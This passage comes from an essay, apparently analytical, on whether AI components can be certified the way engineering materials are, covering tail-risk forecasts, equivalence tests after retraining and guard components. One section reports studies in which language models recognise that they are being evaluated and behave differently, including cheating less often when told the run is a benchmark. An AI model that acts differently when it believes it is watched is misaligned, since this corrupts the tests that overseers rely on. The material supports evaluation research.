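| Jones and colleagues | Forecast | The riskiest of many future queries from the same source | Only if the tail continues as fitted |
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate | The risk of one tested query | As evidence of low risk, without a guaranteed maximum |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Proved lower bound | The minimum risk of one tested prompt | It can't |
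| Wadhwa and colleagues | Proved lower and upper bounds | The range of risk for one tested prompt | As proof, for short answers and loose limits |

These results fail in a different way when users send a kind of query that the test didn't contain. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual code that the model's safety training didn't cover, and the model answers half of these harmfully. At 10 million queries a day, the model would give 50 harmful answers daily. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including any query in that code.

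If the test set contains only ordinary queries, the forecast for new queries will be much too low. This can happen even when the ten highest scores lie on a perfectly straight line and the estimates for the tested queries are all correct. The proved bounds remain true, but they cover only the tested prompts, so they don't reveal the higher risk from others. This is an extreme form of distribution shift, and taking more samples of the same test queries doesn't help.

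*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificial prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, for example by treating a chance of one in 1,000 as three successive chances of one in ten, and can need as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates depend on the prompts, and they changed substantially when the researchers used a different model to generate them. The researchers advise using the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often users will see the problem.

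Drawing test queries from real use reduces the risk of missing a kind of query, but the test can still differ from real use in other ways. Williams and colleagues used real conversations to predict how often a new model would engage in a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than to a change in what users asked.

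Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as they change. The data would then include new kinds of query, but only after the model had begun answering them.

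## Can a learned component be qualified like a material?

The published strength of a carbon-fibre tape is useful to aircraft designers because the tape they buy next year will have nearly the same strength. It is less clear that a learned component has any fixed property to measure. The doubt has four parts:

- Retraining a model or changing its prompt makes it a different component.
- Success at two tested points doesn't imply success between them.
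- No physical theory tells engineers which combination of loads is worst.
- A capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Freezing the model mostly solves the problem of retraining, and random sampling avoids the problem of gaps between tested points but supports a weaker claim. Engineers have only partial solutions for unknown combinations and for models that detect when they are being tested.

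### Freezing a version and recertifying the next

A frozen model is in one way more uniform than an alloy, because every copy has the same weights and one test programme covers them all. An operator who holds the weights can check that nobody has changed them, but one who uses a model through an online service often can't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

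After a change, the safest course is to repeat the whole test on fresh data. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this for small changes by breaking a few specimens to check that new material is equivalent to the original. Kaplan's method is a possible counterpart for language models:

1. Ask one version the same questions twice, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
2. Train copies on known amounts of harmful advice, to learn how large a change the questions can detect.
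3. Put the same questions to the old and new versions, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
4. If there is no clear difference, report how large a change could still be hiding, and compare it with a limit such as five percentage points.

This can be stricter than the test for composites, in which a factory passes unless its specimens are clearly weaker.

Kaplan tried the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. He trained one copy on correct medical advice and another on advice that was 75% harmful, and asked both 180 questions about whether they would seek more resources or access than a task needs. With reasoning switched on, the second copy gave the acceptable answer 1.2 points less often (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher), so it would have passed as equivalent under a five-point limit. With reasoning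 switched off, the second copy was 30 points worse.

Operators often shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save money, so an equivalence test for models would have to cover every setting that operators may use. Temperature and moisture matter in the same way for composites. A factory's panels might match the original material at room temperature but be too weak when hot and wet, so the equivalence test for composites covers both conditions.

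The questions also have to cover more than the behaviour the developer meant to change. Kaplan cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In his own preliminary run, the average score across seven traits didn't change, although two traits clearly did. Eight specimens can be enough for a new batch of tape because the specification already fixes the fibre, the resin and the process, but nothing comparable limits what retraining can change in a model.

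Equivalence testing may not save trials when the failure rate has to be low. Suppose a network's failure rate is certified to be below 1% with 95% confidence, and engineers want to show that a retrained version stays below 1.1%. They run both versions on the same scenes and look for any that only the new version fails. To show with 95% confidence that such scenes make up less than 0.1% of the total, they need to run 2,995 scenes and find none. Together, the two bounds give at least 90% confidence in the 1.1% limit. Testing the new version directly would give 90% confidence after 209 scenes without a failure. The comparison can still save labelling, because nobody has to check a scene on which both versions give the same output.

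### Between two tested points

Engineers may interpolate a composite's strength between tested temperatures because they know roughly how the resin softens. They have no such knowledge of how sensor noise affects the simulated walking robot, whose failure rate rose from 0.8% without noise to 92% at a noise strength of 0.05.

To fill the gap with more tests, engineers would need to know a limit on how steeply the failure rate can rise. Suppose it never rises faster than its average rate over that interval, about 18 percentage points for each 0.01 of noise. To keep any hidden rise between neighbouring tests below one point, they would have to test about every 0.0011, or 46 steps across the interval. Using 46 steps for each of five kinds of disturbance gives about 200 million combinations. The real curve may be much steeper than its average in places, so even this grid could miss a peak.

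If engineers draw settings at random from the whole range, they can bound the average failure rate over that range, even if performance changes abruptly between the tested points. But they can't rule out a narrow band in which the network always fails.

Materials can change abruptly too, as wet composites do near their glass transition temperature. The difference is that engineers can measure that temperature and keep the aircraft well below it.

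### Which combination is worst

Nuclear engineers limit the cases they must consider by choosing "design basis events", such as the largest tsunami they consider credible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that it may be difficult to list enough such events for an AI system. No theory predicts how a particular network will respond to fog, a scratched lens and an unusual road sign together, even though physics can predict how fog scatters light.

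Kaplan's experiment found a large, unexpected interaction between harmful training and turning off a model's reasoning. Turning off reasoning alone lowered the share of acceptable answers from about 95% to 85%, and harmful training with reasoning on had almost no effect, but the two changes together lowered the share to about 55%. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide some of the harm, so the explanation can't just be that the model reasons its way to a better answer.

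Testers can search for bad combinations of disturbances, or test every pair and assume that larger groups cause no new failures. Neither gives them reason to believe they have found the worst case.

Hardware engineers also miss loads and combinations. The 1974 standard for reactor cables didn't require the simultaneous exposure to radiation and steam that damaged Bustard's cable. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function whose engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. They also say that investigators have traced accidents of modern aircraft to mistakes in requirements of this kind, and never to a failure to check that a system met its specification.

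A theory of materials therefore doesn't guarantee that engineers will test the right conditions. It does give them a much shorter list of candidates.

### Models that recognise a test

A steel bolt can't respond to being tested, but a language model may be able to tell from clues in its input that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. They also summarise several results from 2025.

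The table adds two measurements of what models do without being asked. One is from Anthropic's audits, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The other is from an OpenAI study, with figures from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

| Year | Models | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nine leading models | Telling tests from real use when asked | Up to 83% overall, 95% for agents' tasks |
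| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of tests for scheming in which its reasoning mentioned evaluation | Up to a third |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated awareness of tests over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| 2026 | Twelve models | Telling tests from real use when asked | 76% to 89% |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which awareness appeared to affect a choice | 43%, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models |
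| 2026 | Six OpenAI models | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned evaluation | 57.0% to 83.7% in a test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. But in each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was the best at telling the transcripts apart.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the change can be for better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the six OpenAI models in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test than in the real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

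The likely reason is that the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The match between test and real cases was only approximate.

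Other models behaved better when told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added one sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports a study of ten mostly older models. How often a model followed a rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether it was told that anyone might be monitoring.

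### What this does to a bound

Suppose a model treats a share $a_T$ of the test cases as tests, and a share $a_U$ of the cases in real use. In the worst case, it fails only when it doesn't think it is in a test. If $u$ is the upper bound on its failure rate in the test, and $a_T$ is larger than $a_U$, the failure rate in use could be as high as

$$u\,\frac{1-a_U}{1-a_T}.$$

After 299 test cases without a failure, $u$ is 1%. If the model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, its failure rate in use could be as high as 4.5%. Testers would need 1,347 cases without a failure to bring that limit back to 1%. If the model recognises 99% of test cases, the limit after 299 cases rises to 90%, and if it recognises all of them, the test gives no limit.

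This correction assumes that recognition is the only relevant difference between the test and real use, and that testers know both shares. They probably don't know them, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A bound from simulated tests must therefore also assume that the model would behave at least as well in real use. The six OpenAI models did so in one test, but Fable 5.2 did the opposite in another, so developers can't count on this as a safety margin.

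More realistic tests help for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment may seem real to one generation of models and artificial to the next, so developers would have to check the test again for each generation. Replaying real conversations also partly helps, and OpenAI has extended this method to agents that use tools. But Li and colleagues found that the model that had written the original conversation still affected how test-like it seemed, even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end.

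Auditing a random sample of real use avoids most of this problem but is possible only after release. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't see such data because users' conversations are private. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures.

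Most of this doesn't apply to a camera network or a robot's control policy. They may respond to flaws in a simulator, but there is no evidence that they adjust their behaviour to the purpose of a test.

### Is a specified domain plus random testing enough?

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's three central requirements: a precise statistical definition of the conditions of use, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from those conditions. Auditors also examine the development team, the data and the monitoring plans.

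This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the component. If the samples come from the conditions of use, the bound holds whether or not the network is smooth and no matter which loads interact. Levy and Perl's proposal for regulators relies on the same idea, while EASA's learning assurance adds much more evidence about how developers built the model.

If certified systems exceeded their limits too often, that would be evidence against the claim that a learned component can be qualified like a material. If auditors tested 100 systems at 95% confidence, at most about five should receive a certificate and then exceed their limits. Twelve or more would do so by chance less than 0.5% of the time. A defender could reply that the auditors had defined the conditions badly or that the conditions had since changed. Schweighofer and colleagues do list poor domain definitions and missing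 controls for drift among the common problems in their audits. But the reply is good only if the written definition lets an outsider decide in advance whether a case is covered. Otherwise, a developer could excuse any failure by saying it fell outside the defined conditions.

### Does high reliability require understanding?

Steven Byrnes worked at an engineering firm whose products included missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he says his colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and had detailed models of how it worked. They tested it mainly to compare many measurements with the models' predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked. The probe's component worked on its first flight, even though nobody could test it in the sun's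 atmosphere beforehand.

On this view, passing a test is weak evidence of how a component will perform in new conditions unless engineers understand why it passed. Byrnes is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself. Nobody could specify everything such a system should do, because its value would lie in finding things nobody had thought of. He argues that specifying only what it must not do, such as break the law, would not be enough either, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow their spirit.

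Waymo's record is some evidence that deep understanding isn't always needed. Its cars depend on neural networks that nobody can explain in the way Byrnes describes, yet they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Stronger evidence would be a series of poorly understood components that stayed within their certified limits in conditions very different from the tests. The best reply is that Waymo could test for years in the cities where its cars now drive, and learn from minor failures. Byrnes worries about systems that will face conditions nobody can sample, where the first serious failure may be irreversible. In the discussion below his essay, he accepts that language models could become 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but doubts that this reliability would carry over to unusual situations.

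### Can a guard replace trust in the learned part?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that random tests, attempts to provoke failures and similar methods give very low confidence in a learned component. They would guard it with a simpler component that engineers can thoroughly verify. A reactor's protection system, for example, can keep the core within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of what happens inside it. A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

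The guard has to be simple enough for a proof to cover every proposal, because testing it instead would save little. Suppose a learned planner proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 runs, and the whole system may act unsafely only once in a million. The guard may then miss at most one unsafe proposal in 1,000. To show this at 95% confidence, it must catch 2,995 unsafe proposals without a miss. Collecting that many from ordinary operation would take about three million runs, as many as testing the whole system directly. Testers could invent unsafe proposals, but they would then have to assume that these resemble the real ones.

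This position would be hard to defend if important functions had no simple check. A guard must itself detect pedestrians to notice that a camera network has missed one, and it may need another neural network to do so. Language-model guardrails have this weakness, since two of them often miss the same attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that designers should then change the system, for example by adding radar and limiting the car's speed, or accept that the function isn't suitable for critical use. But a guard protects only against hazards its designers have dealt with, and the 737's designers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

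### What research is missing?

The National Academies conclude that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, so developers need ways to achieve a verified level of accuracy in every part of the operational design domain. They also need better tools for specifying training data, checking that a model hasn't relied on misleading clues, and measuring how uncertain its answers are.

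Unfamiliar objects make qualification particularly difficult. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns only the features that separate them, so it may not distinguish a new kind of vehicle that differs from both in some other way. Developers can test a novelty detector on objects they left out of training, but they have to assume that these objects represent the new ones the system will encounter. The National Academies say that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

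Components built with current methods would be good evidence against this assessment if they met a separate bound in every scenario, including rare ones, and their novelty detectors worked as well in service as in testing. One could still object that this evidence covers only the novelties that have appeared so far. This is less of a problem for composites, because an aircraft is unlikely to encounter a new kind of heat.

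The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining their systems. This conflicts with freezing the model, since every new version needs a new certificate. A developer who retrains monthly and tests 50 scenarios would need 14,950 new cases a month to show a failure rate below 1% in each scenario, even if nothing failed. Frequent testing also creates more chances for a bad version to pass. If all 12 versions in a year had a failure rate just above the limit in one scenario and no failures elsewhere, there would be a 46% chance that at least one received a certificate.
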